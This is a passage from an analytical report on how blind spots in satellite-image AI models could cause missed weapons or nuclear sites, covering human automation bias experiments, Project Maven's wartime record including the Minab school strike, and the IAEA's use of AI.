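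This method is probably better at noticing an unfamiliar landscape than an unfamiliar object. A launcher 15 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 480 of the million pixels in a tile, or 0.05%, so it may barely change the summary. Fresh snow changes almost every pixel. An organisation could use the warning to learn that its model is being used on a region or season it was not trained for, and then have analysts check those images by eye. It should not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that no new type of launcher is present.

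Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning. Suppose two models each detect 30% of unfamiliar sites. If their errors are independent, both detect 9%, both miss 49%, and they disagree on the other 42%. Sending the disagreements to an analyst would raise the detection rate from 30% to 51%. But models trained on the same images miss many of the same sites, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

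### A second sensor

Radar can reveal objects that cloud or darkness hides from an optical satellite, and a radar model cannot rely on colour as a shortcut. In tests by Spanier and colleagues, the radar detector found 83% of platforms in the North Sea, 87% in the Gulf of Mexico and 93% in the Persian Gulf, although its training data included none of these areas.

Platforms are unusually well suited to radar detection because they stay still and their metal structures appear bright against dark water. The researchers combined all the radar images from three months into a single median image, which removed ships and other moving objects, but would also remove a launcher that stopped for two hours.

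Timing is also a problem in training. Hasan and colleagues paired each optical image with radar data from up to 15 days before or after it. That gap is short enough for forests and buildings, but a vehicle in one image may be missing from the other. To learn what a mobile launcher looks like on both sensors, a model would need pairs taken at almost the same time. Adding radar also does little to help with unfamiliar designs if the developer trains the radar and optical models on the same known sites.

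### Checking images that the model passed as empty

Analysts can examine a random sample of the tiles a model rejected. If the sample is 1% of the rejected tiles and contains three launchers, the model has missed about 300. Of all these remedies, only this review measures misses directly. Tests on known sites leave out unknown ones, and warning signals flag only the images that a model or a second sensor marks as unusual. A random sample is as likely to include a launcher tile that the model confidently rejected as any other rejected tile.

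The time needed to find a model's misses depends mainly on how common they are. If a model overlooks trucks in 1% of the tiles it rejects, analysts will find about ten such tiles in a 17-hour review of 1,000 rejected tiles. Rare targets take far longer to find. Suppose the model has missed two sites in a million tiles. A review of 10,000 tiles takes 167 hours and has only a 2% chance of including either site. For a 95% chance of including at least one, analysts would need to spend nearly 13,000 hours examining about 78% of the tiles.

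It is therefore easy to read too much into a review that finds no missed sites. If reviewers check 10,000 tiles and find none, the organisation can say with 95% confidence only that the model missed fewer than about 300 sites in the million tiles. That limit is almost useless if the organisation expected only ten sites in total.

Analysts can improve their chance of finding misses by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as snow-covered ground near roads. Suppose 50,000 of the million tiles fit that description, and analysts review 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest. If both missed sites were among the 50,000, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 2% to 19% for the same amount of work. To estimate the total number of misses, analysts would count each miss found in the snowy tiles as 10 and each miss found elsewhere as 190, because they reviewed one tile in 10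 and one in 190. They must still sample the other tiles, or they would measure misses only where they already suspected them.

Large targets also take much less time to check for than small ones. The stretch of Chinese coast in the Missouri experiment would fill nearly a million tiles of the size used here, and checking them at a minute each would take more than 16,000 hours. The students searched all of it in about 60 hours each, presumably because a missile site is big enough to spot without zooming in on every field. A full check by eye is therefore practical for fixed missile sites, at least in an area of that size, but not for single vehicles.

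The student reviewers found 85% of the known sites on average, so a count of the model's misses based on their review would probably be too low. Dividing the count by 0.85 would correct it only if the sites the model missed were no harder for people to see than the others.

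## Experiments with analysts: do people catch what the model misses?

When people look at every image and use a model's marks as a guide, they often overlook what the model overlooks. Researchers have found this in experiments with online workers, nuclear experts and radiologists. The results weaken the common argument that AI errors will be caught because a person makes the final decision. Even so, reviewing every image is a more plausible safeguard than reviewing only the tiles a model has flagged, which cannot reveal missed detections.

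### Searching for a letter T

The experiments closest to nuclear inspection come from Sandia National Laboratories, which also made the Limbo images. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022) presents the main results, and *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account.

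The researchers recruited participants through a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants looked at 120 images, each with ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background, and had to say whether each image contained a target, a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters had off-centre crossbars and looked more like an L. In most of the experiments, 60% of the images contained a target.

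In all but the first experiment, some images had a blue box around one letter. The researchers told participants that a machine-learning algorithm had placed the boxes and might not always be right. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves, which let them set exactly how often the "model" was wrong and in what way.

Without boxes, participants were right 79% of the time, with 90% accuracy on images without a T and 72% on images with one. The 2024 account gives slightly different figures, 80% overall and 74% of targets found. Even without AI, people missed about a quarter of the targets.

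Boxes that were right only half the time raised overall accuracy to 87%, and boxes that were right 95% of the time raised it to 97%. Some of this gain may have come from switching to workers with a record of reliable work. But when the researchers went back to ordinary workers and used boxes that were right 70% of the time, overall accuracy was still between 80% and 91%, depending on the errors and instructions.

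### Why a miss is harder to catch than a false alarm

Participants could catch a false alarm just by looking at the letter inside the box, but to catch a miss they had to search the whole image with nothing to show them where to look. When the model was 90% accurate, the reliable workers caught 89% of its false alarms but only 52% of its misses.

In another experiment, with ordinary workers, some participants saw boxes drawn by a model whose only errors were misses. They caught 48% of the misses when the model was 70% accurate, 43% when it was 80% accurate and 37% when it was 90% accurate. People without boxes found 74% of the targets, so the boxes seem to have made people worse at finding targets that the model missed.

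Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, explains only part of this. Participants who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, which suggests they had not checked the box. When the model missed a target, right and wrong answers took about equally long. Matzen and colleagues infer that participants looked for unmarked targets but did not always find them.

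Gastelum and colleagues concluded in 2022 that people catch fewer errors as a model becomes more accurate, but the fuller results support this less strongly. The fall in errors caught, from 48% to 37%, was not statistically significant. In a test where two thirds of the errors were misses, a larger fall, from 46% to 26%, was significant, but later experiments showed no consistent decline. Some participants saw only four misses each, which makes small differences hard to measure.

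### How AI could make a blind spot worse

These results allow a rough estimate of what happens when an analyst and a model with a blind spot examine the same images. If the analyst accepts every correct box, their joint detection rate is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*,

where *d* is the model's detection rate and *h* is the share of its misses that the analyst catches. Suppose the analyst would find 74% of sites alone but catches only 37% of the model's misses. For familiar sites, which the model in the earlier example detects 95% of the time, the joint rate is 97%. For unfamiliar sites, which it detects 30% of the time, the joint rate is 56%.

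The analyst would therefore detect more of the familiar sites with AI but fewer of the unfamiliar ones. If eight sites in ten are familiar, the overall detection rate rises from 74% to 89%, so an organisation that measured only that rate would conclude that AI had helped. With these figures, AI reduces detection of any type of site that the model finds less than about 59% of the time.

Nobody has measured these rates for satellite analysts, and real misses would differ from those in the letter task. The researchers chose which targets their model would miss, whereas a model with a blind spot misses targets that have something in common. Analysts who knew about the blind spot could search the relevant images more carefully, but those who didn't might also have trouble with an unfamiliar design.

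### Cooling towers and nuclear experts

Sandia's researchers also tested people on photographs of real structures. Participants had to decide whether each photograph showed a cooling tower with the curved, narrow-waisted shape often seen at nuclear plants. The other photographs showed similar objects, such as smokestacks and windmills. Participants saw them all either without help or with boxes from a simulated AI that were right 80% of the time.

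Online workers did worse when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. A small group of Sandia's own experts on the nuclear fuel cycle benefited when the AI was right, and when it missed a tower, they were about as accurate as they were without help.

This experiment is the best evidence that trained inspectors could resist a model's errors. But it included so few experts that it could easily have missed a moderate amount of harm. Recognising a cooling tower in a photograph is also easy for a nuclear expert, while a camouflaged launcher in a satellite image may be hard for anyone to see. Gastelum and colleagues expect that inspectors facing unfamiliar technology may behave more like novices.

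Medical experiments suggest that experience reduces automation bias but may not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, false AI marks on brain scans swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Both results concern wrong suggestions, which are easier to check than a target the AI has left unmarked.

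### Rare targets

More than half of the images in the letter task contained a target. In a search for hidden missile sites, nearly all the images contain no target, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

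Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people searching for rare targets become more inclined to answer "absent", but found no reliable change in their ability to tell a target from other objects. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

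The effect may be smaller in practice than in the laboratory. It was stronger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, because people who were constantly told that images were empty came to expect nothing. Satellite analysts rarely get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals published the striking results and not the others. On the other hand, few of the experiments used targets as rare as one image in a hundred.

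Screening by AI makes targets more common in the analyst's queue, but they often remain rare enough that people tend to miss them. In the earlier search for ten sites in a million tiles, the high threshold produced a queue in which 0.8% of the tiles contained a site. That is hundreds of times the original share, but still below the 1% at which Wolfe's participants missed so many targets. Fewer than two in a million of the rejected tiles would contain a site, so an analyst who checked a sample of them for missed sites would be especially likely to overlook any it contained.

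People can still catch most real targets when few of the candidates are real. Real sites were about as rare among the candidates in the Missouri search, but novices accepted about 92% of the real ones the software showed them, probably because missile sites are large and distinctive.

### Radiologists and military cadets

Experiments of this kind with professional satellite analysts are hard to find. Radiologists are the closest well-studied group, because they also search complicated images for rare, important targets.

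*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also paused on slightly fewer points per second in these images when they used AI.

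Some of the fall may have occurred because the readers became less willing to report cancer in the second round. When the tool had wrongly marked a healthy breast, they correctly cleared it 39% of the time with AI, compared with 21% without. The study would have needed a second reading without AI to rule out this explanation. The researchers had also deliberately selected many cases that the tool got wrong. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the study used only one company's software and that the readers had little experience working with AI.

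*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) reports a similar pattern. AI improved overall accuracy considerably, but readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality.

Other medical studies are more encouraging. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) examined 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 where the AI had missed a fracture. Professionals can therefore catch an AI's misses, but the study does not show how often they do, because the count excludes misses that most of the radiologists accepted. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists giving a second opinion were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI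 than one from a human colleague.

In a large screening trial discussed by radiologists interviewed in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), women whose mammograms were read with AI support had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screening rounds than women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists. The trial is stronger evidence about AI's overall value than a test containing many AI errors. Its result is compatible with the reader experiments, because AI can reduce the total number of missed cancers while making people worse at finding the ones it overlooks.

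The closest military experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they overlook something because an AI failed to flag it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education, after adjustment for other differences. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have helped, though they did not test this directly.

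### Thresholds, displays and instructions

Gastelum and colleagues and the mammography researchers all recommend setting models to miss fewer targets, even if that means more false alarms, because people are better at rejecting false alarms than at catching misses. An IAEA analyst who was unsure about a flag could also ask a colleague, but a miss would give nobody a reason to ask. Extra marks do take time to check. The mammography readers spent 25 seconds on a case with no AI marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The mammography researchers therefore advised against increasing the number of marks.

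Changing when the marks appear may also help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing marks immediately with showing them after people had searched the image themselves. Searching first reduced misses without increasing false alarms. Few people chose to see the marks when they were optional. Searching first is slow, so it suits satellite images of a few important sites better than those of a whole country.

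In the letter task, the wording of the instructions made a surprising difference to the share of the model's misses that participants caught, as the table shows.

| Instruction | Model 70% accurate | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images are important | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images without a T are most important | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Watch for model errors in general | 35% | 35% | 41% |
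| Watch for missed targets | 30% | 31% | 32% |

Warning people specifically about misses did not reliably help. Telling them that the images without a T were most important worked better, apparently because they then searched images without boxes more thoroughly to confirm that they were empty. An organisation could apply this by asking analysts to confirm that unmarked images are empty as well as review the marks. Even with the best instruction, participants missed about half or more of the unmarked targets.

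Practice could counter the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short sessions with many targets, and feedback on every answer, made people more willing to report targets when they went back to searching for rare ones. Analysts could do similar exercises with images of known launchers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cautions that the effect has generally been hard to reduce.

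Users also need a realistic idea of how good their model is. When the simulated model was right only half the time, participants who overestimated its accuracy gave the correct answer on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. The second group may have estimated correctly because they noticed the model's errors, so telling people the true figure might not produce the same improvement. Hall quotes an editorial on the mammography study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. An equivalent test for a satellite model could report detection rates by region, season and design, so analysts know which unmarked images to search again.

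## Military systems in use: field tests and wartime record

Armed forces publish very little about how often their image models miss objects. The public record is mainly one US Air Force test, a few accuracy figures for Project Maven, and journalists' investigations of strikes that killed civilians. Much of it concerns drones as well as satellites, and almost none of it separates missed detections from other errors.

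### A missile recogniser and a change of angle

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that testers first gave the program data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program had performed well in perfect conditions, but after the change it was right only about 25% of the time.

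Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence, which remained at 90%. That figure implied 10 errors in every 100 answers, but the program made about 75. Sending low-confidence answers to an analyst would probably have caught few of these errors, as Lehmann and colleagues found with simulated cloud. Simpson blamed the data rather than the algorithm, saying, "It's because we fed it the wrong training data."

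This is the closest thing in the public record to a case of training-data bias in a military system. In the published remarks, Simpson does not say how many images the testers used, whether the sensors were on satellites or aircraft, or how accurate the program was before the change. The 25% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that the program found only a quarter of the missiles, or that only a quarter of its flags were correct, in which case it may have found every missile but raised many false alarms.

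The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed together. The testers could have separated these effects by changing one at a time, for example by showing the program a single missile from above. To confirm that the training data caused the fall in accuracy, they would have needed to retrain the program on suitable overhead images and repeat the test, as the *WILDS* researchers did with images from later years. If accuracy had still been low, the reason might have been that the second sensor showed the missiles less clearly. Simpson's explanation is plausible, since the Zhousidun warship detector also did worst in near-vertical views, but his account does not prove it.

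Armed forces often have many images from one viewpoint and few from others, because the other views were of no use on the battlefield. The scarce view can even be the one from overhead, which is the usual view in satellite images. Simpson's program struggled with overhead views.

### What Project Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, then became the main industrial partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the programme's image models from the software platform that displays their results. Press reports often treat the two as the same thing.

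The image models find and label objects in satellite images and drone video. The NGA took charge of them in January 2023. Palantir's platform, Maven Smart System, shows the models' labels on a map alongside other information. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A user sees a yellow box around a possible target, checks the label, compares the available weapons and can order a strike from the same screen. A wrong target on that screen could come from an image model or from any of the other sources.

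The volume of images is a clear reason to automate. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites. At that rate, keeping up with this one supplier would take about 31,000 analysts.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in May 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS has since estimated that Maven Smart System has about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the platform would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

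NATO allies use Maven Smart System too. NATO has been testing eight AI models on its classified network to see whether it can offer geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) as a service, according to AFCEA's *NATO Tests AI Capabilities Within Geospatial Intelligence*. Giuseppe Nobile, who heads the geographic and space services section at NATO headquarters, said that a report produced with the help of AI might be labelled "GEOINT AI assessment". Such a label would help readers check reported findings, but it would help less with missed detections, because an image in which the model flagged nothing might never lead to a report.

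### Accuracy figures, old and new

In her book *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson writes that the first generation of Maven models detected objects with an accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, relays these figures.

By 2024 the models had improved but were still less accurate than people. Manson reported for Bloomberg that year that Maven was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Distribution shift would be expected to cause a fall of that size, but bad weather also makes objects harder for anyone to see. Testing analysts on the same images would help separate the two effects. If their accuracy had also fallen to 30%, better training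 data might not have helped the model much.

The NGA now describes its models much more favourably. On its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency says Maven has helped military commands in several ways, including by improving accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures, target types or test conditions for this claim. Image models have improved a great deal since 2024, so Maven's average accuracy is probably well above 60% by now, and it may be better than an analyst's on many tasks.

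A model can beat people on average and still do badly on unfamiliar sites. The model in the earlier example found 82% of sites overall but only 30% of the unfamiliar ones. Only separate results for unfamiliar cases could rule out such a weakness. The NGA evidently thinks there is more to do, since it has launched a pilot scheme to accredit models and planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling data.

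Most of the newer public measurements are of speed. Whitworth said that in an exercise, one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. A team of 20 at Fort Bragg matched the performance of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. None of these figures measures how many targets the models missed. A team would finish sooner if its model flagged fewer launchers, because it would have less to check.

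### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12, by UN and Iranian counts. The United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Air Force Times reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target.

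The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images showed its separation from the base long before the war. The table combines an Amnesty International analysis cited by Livingstone, a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a summary of American press reports by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

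| Date | Evidence that the site had changed |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A new wall separates the school from the base. |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Separate entrances appear. |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth. |
| 2018 | Images show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the changes and records them. |

The analyst's note went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found. A preliminary inquiry had already found that Central Command relied on target coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*.

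On this account, the failure lay in reference data, the records that people and software look up when they choose a target. Training data, by contrast, shapes a model before anyone uses it. Correcting the database entry would have stopped the school from being listed as a military site, with no need to retrain a model. Better training images could have led to a correction only if someone had also run a model on recent images of the site and acted on the result.

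The error also made a civilian building look like a military one, which is the opposite of missing a weapon. Somebody failed to act on a visible change, and a change-detection model might have helped. But no public evidence shows that such a model was run on images of the school and missed the new wall or the playground. To demonstrate training-data bias, investigators would need a record of the model's output on those images and a test showing that it performed worse on such sites because its training data lacked similar examples.

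Old records could also bias training data. If a developer used the outdated database to label training images, the model would learn that a building with a playground was part of a naval base. None of the reports on Minab suggests that such mislabelling contributed to the strike.

The role of language models is less clear. The Decoder reported that Maven Smart System included Anthropic's language model, Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A language model working from the outdated record could have repeated the error in it, however well its developers had trained the model.

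People may have relied on Maven for a check it was not doing. Some staff at Central Command had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets, according to 凤凰网. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. Yet The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify it. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were based on the age of a record and the staff expected Maven to detect errors in its content.

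Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. The Associated Press (2026) reported in early July that there was still no final account of the strike after more than 120 days. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry had been with a military command for months and that leaders had held off ordering the standard review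 of the intelligence.

In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased review that reportedly cited outdated intelligence, reliance on Palantir's system, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The headline goes further than the reported findings, which list AI as one of several contributing factors. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public explanation comes mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom may have an interest in who or what is blamed.

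### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates Maven's arrival at Somalia's Baledogle airbase to December 2017, based on Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny gives the figures for the two years on either side.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
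|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll roughly tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported casualties also rose, but the numbers are so small that chance could easily explain the difference. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the figures support that finding, but they are much weaker evidence that Maven increased harm.

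American policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to carry out strikes, according to The War Horse. Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes both policies.

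The casualty counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. A firmer analysis would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, all under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI.

Unfamiliar terrain is also an unlikely cause of any errors in Somalia, because Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Manson describes low accuracy on new terrain, and The Intercept does not say that this applied to Somalia. If poor training data did cause errors there, the footage may have lacked particular people, vehicles or situations.

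An attack in Syria shows why better detection does not necessarily protect civilians. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat later told NPR that he was on his way home with two friends when helicopters hit their vehicle. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. On Shabibi's account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A vehicle detector cannot determine whether the people inside are fighters, so that required a separate judgement.

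Even the military may not know which strikes used AI. The United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, later said that Maven had helped to identify them. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as a civilian killed in those strikes. Asked about the use of AI, Central Command replied that it "did not know". Without a record of what the model flagged and who accepted it, investigators cannot trace a mistake to the model, let alone to its training data.

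### The case for faster adoption

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, thinks the United States should worry more about using too little AI. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, August 2026) argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions have failed to keep up. American analysts still scan most images by hand, while China uses automated monitoring across many missions and accepts imperfect results in exchange for speed and scale. Pierson wants machines to search first by default, and analysts to scan by hand only when a case demands it.

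A model with a poor detection rate can still find more targets than analysts do, because analysts miss every target in the images they have no time to examine. Suppose they have time for 5% of the images and detect 84% of the targets in them. If the targets are spread evenly across the images, the analysts will find only about 4% of the total. A model that screens every image and detects 30% of the targets would find about seven times as many, though analysts would still have to deal with its false alarms.

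Analysts do better in this comparison if they know where to look. If the 5% of images they examine contained half the targets, they would find 42% of the total, which is more than the weak model would find but less than a model with a 60% detection rate would. Machine-first searching is therefore a clear improvement for areas that nobody currently examines. It could find fewer targets if it replaced careful searches of important places in conditions where the model performs badly.

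Pierson cautions that models need large numbers of labelled images, including unusual cases and examples of empty ground, but that secrecy rules divide these images among many organisations and often keep developers from the data they need to retrain a model. The difficulty is greatest when targeting requires precise identification. An intelligence analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, while an officer planning a strike may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Pierson also warns that models trained on static datasets "risk rapid obsolescence" as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception.

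These concessions don't defeat Pierson's argument, because she wants the government to pay for continuous labelling, retraining and testing. She also notes that foundation models need fewer labels than older ones. But she gives no detection rates to support calling the technology mature, and the evidence on foundation models suggests that higher accuracy has not reliably narrowed the gaps in performance between places. Pierson recommends fielding systems first and says recommendations that start with governance "begin in the wrong place". The order matters because an organisation that cut back manual scanning before its testing system was ready would lose one of its few ways to discover what its models were missing.

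Her proposal to process images on board satellites could create a similar problem. A satellite that sends down only the parts its model flags saves time and bandwidth, and it can keep working when communications are poor. But if it deletes the rest, analysts can never check what the model rejected. Operators could avoid this by having the satellite also send a small random sample.

### Why missed targets rarely become public

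Public records will contain many more cases like Minab than cases of missed weapons, whichever is more common in practice, because strikes on the wrong target leave wreckage and witnesses and overlooked launchers do not. A military that discovers its model has missed a launcher also has good reason to keep the miss secret so that adversaries cannot exploit it.

For the same reason, the absence of published misses is only weak evidence that there have been few. If each missed launcher had a 1% chance of ever becoming public, there would be a 95% chance that no miss became public if a model had missed 5 launchers, and a 61% chance if it had missed 50. For someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely, hearing of no misses should raise the probability of the lower number only from 50% to 61%.

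Iran's continued attacks on American forces are some indirect evidence that AI models failed to flag weapons in satellite images, but they do not show that this happened. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the first strikes, even though the United States and Israel had hit 13,000 targets in the first month. Some Iranian weapons must have survived or been replaced. Those that survived may have been underground, in places that no satellite photographed at the right time, or known to commanders who chose other targets.

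Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. The systems could still have had a blind spot, because a model that gives a low score to a launcher unlike those in its training data is working as it was trained to.

Armed forces could learn more from hiding places they discover after the event. If they kept the old images and the version of the model they used at the time, they could run that model again on images taken while a launcher was there. Unlike ordinary tests, this would include targets that nobody knew about at the time. They could then retrain the model with similar examples, leaving out the site itself, and see whether it found the launcher. If it did, they would have much better evidence than any public case provides that the original training data caused the miss.

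## Nuclear verification in practice: what AI does and how hidden sites are found

The IAEA has said publicly which tasks it gives to AI and which it keeps for people. So far, AI mainly helps its staff review documents and camera footage. In public accounts, people following up clues, such as a television clip or a speck of uranium, have done much more to uncover hidden nuclear sites than software searching satellite images has.

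### What the IAEA gives to AI

In January 2025, 30 outside experts met IAEA staff in Vienna to discuss AI. The IAEA's workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, gives picking out relevant open-source information and reviewing surveillance footage as examples of tasks where AI already saves effort. Satellite image analysis is not among the examples, but Parada and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI was already helping the agency with it. It is therefore unclear how much the agency relies on AI for this work.

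According to the summary, AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". A safeguards conclusion is the agency's formal finding about a state, for example that all its declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Under this rule, a model cannot clear a country, but it can still influence the conclusion by selecting what people look at.

The experts also warned that models need representative training data, and that errors and distortions in the data can lead to misleading results. They suggested that the agency build its own benchmarks to measure how well satellite-image models perform under the conditions of safeguards work. They also favoured experimenting with synthetic data, provided that somebody checks how well it works in real cases. These are the workshop participants' views, not agency policy, though the safeguards department planned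 to use them in writing its internal rules on AI.

The agency has since made AI one of its strategic initiatives, under the name SGAi. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which lists the capabilities the agency wants outside help with, describes SGAi as an effort to find uses for AI, deploy it and write policies to govern it. The 17 top priorities include analysis tools that use AI and the ability to process radar and other new kinds of satellite data. The list does not include the satellite-image benchmarks that the experts suggested, although the agency's more detailed technical plans may cover them. Money is a constraint because the regular budget pays for inspections, while new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions.

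The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is nearly 60% more than in 2023, but probably still few enough for analysts to look at all of them without help.

### Reviewing camera footage

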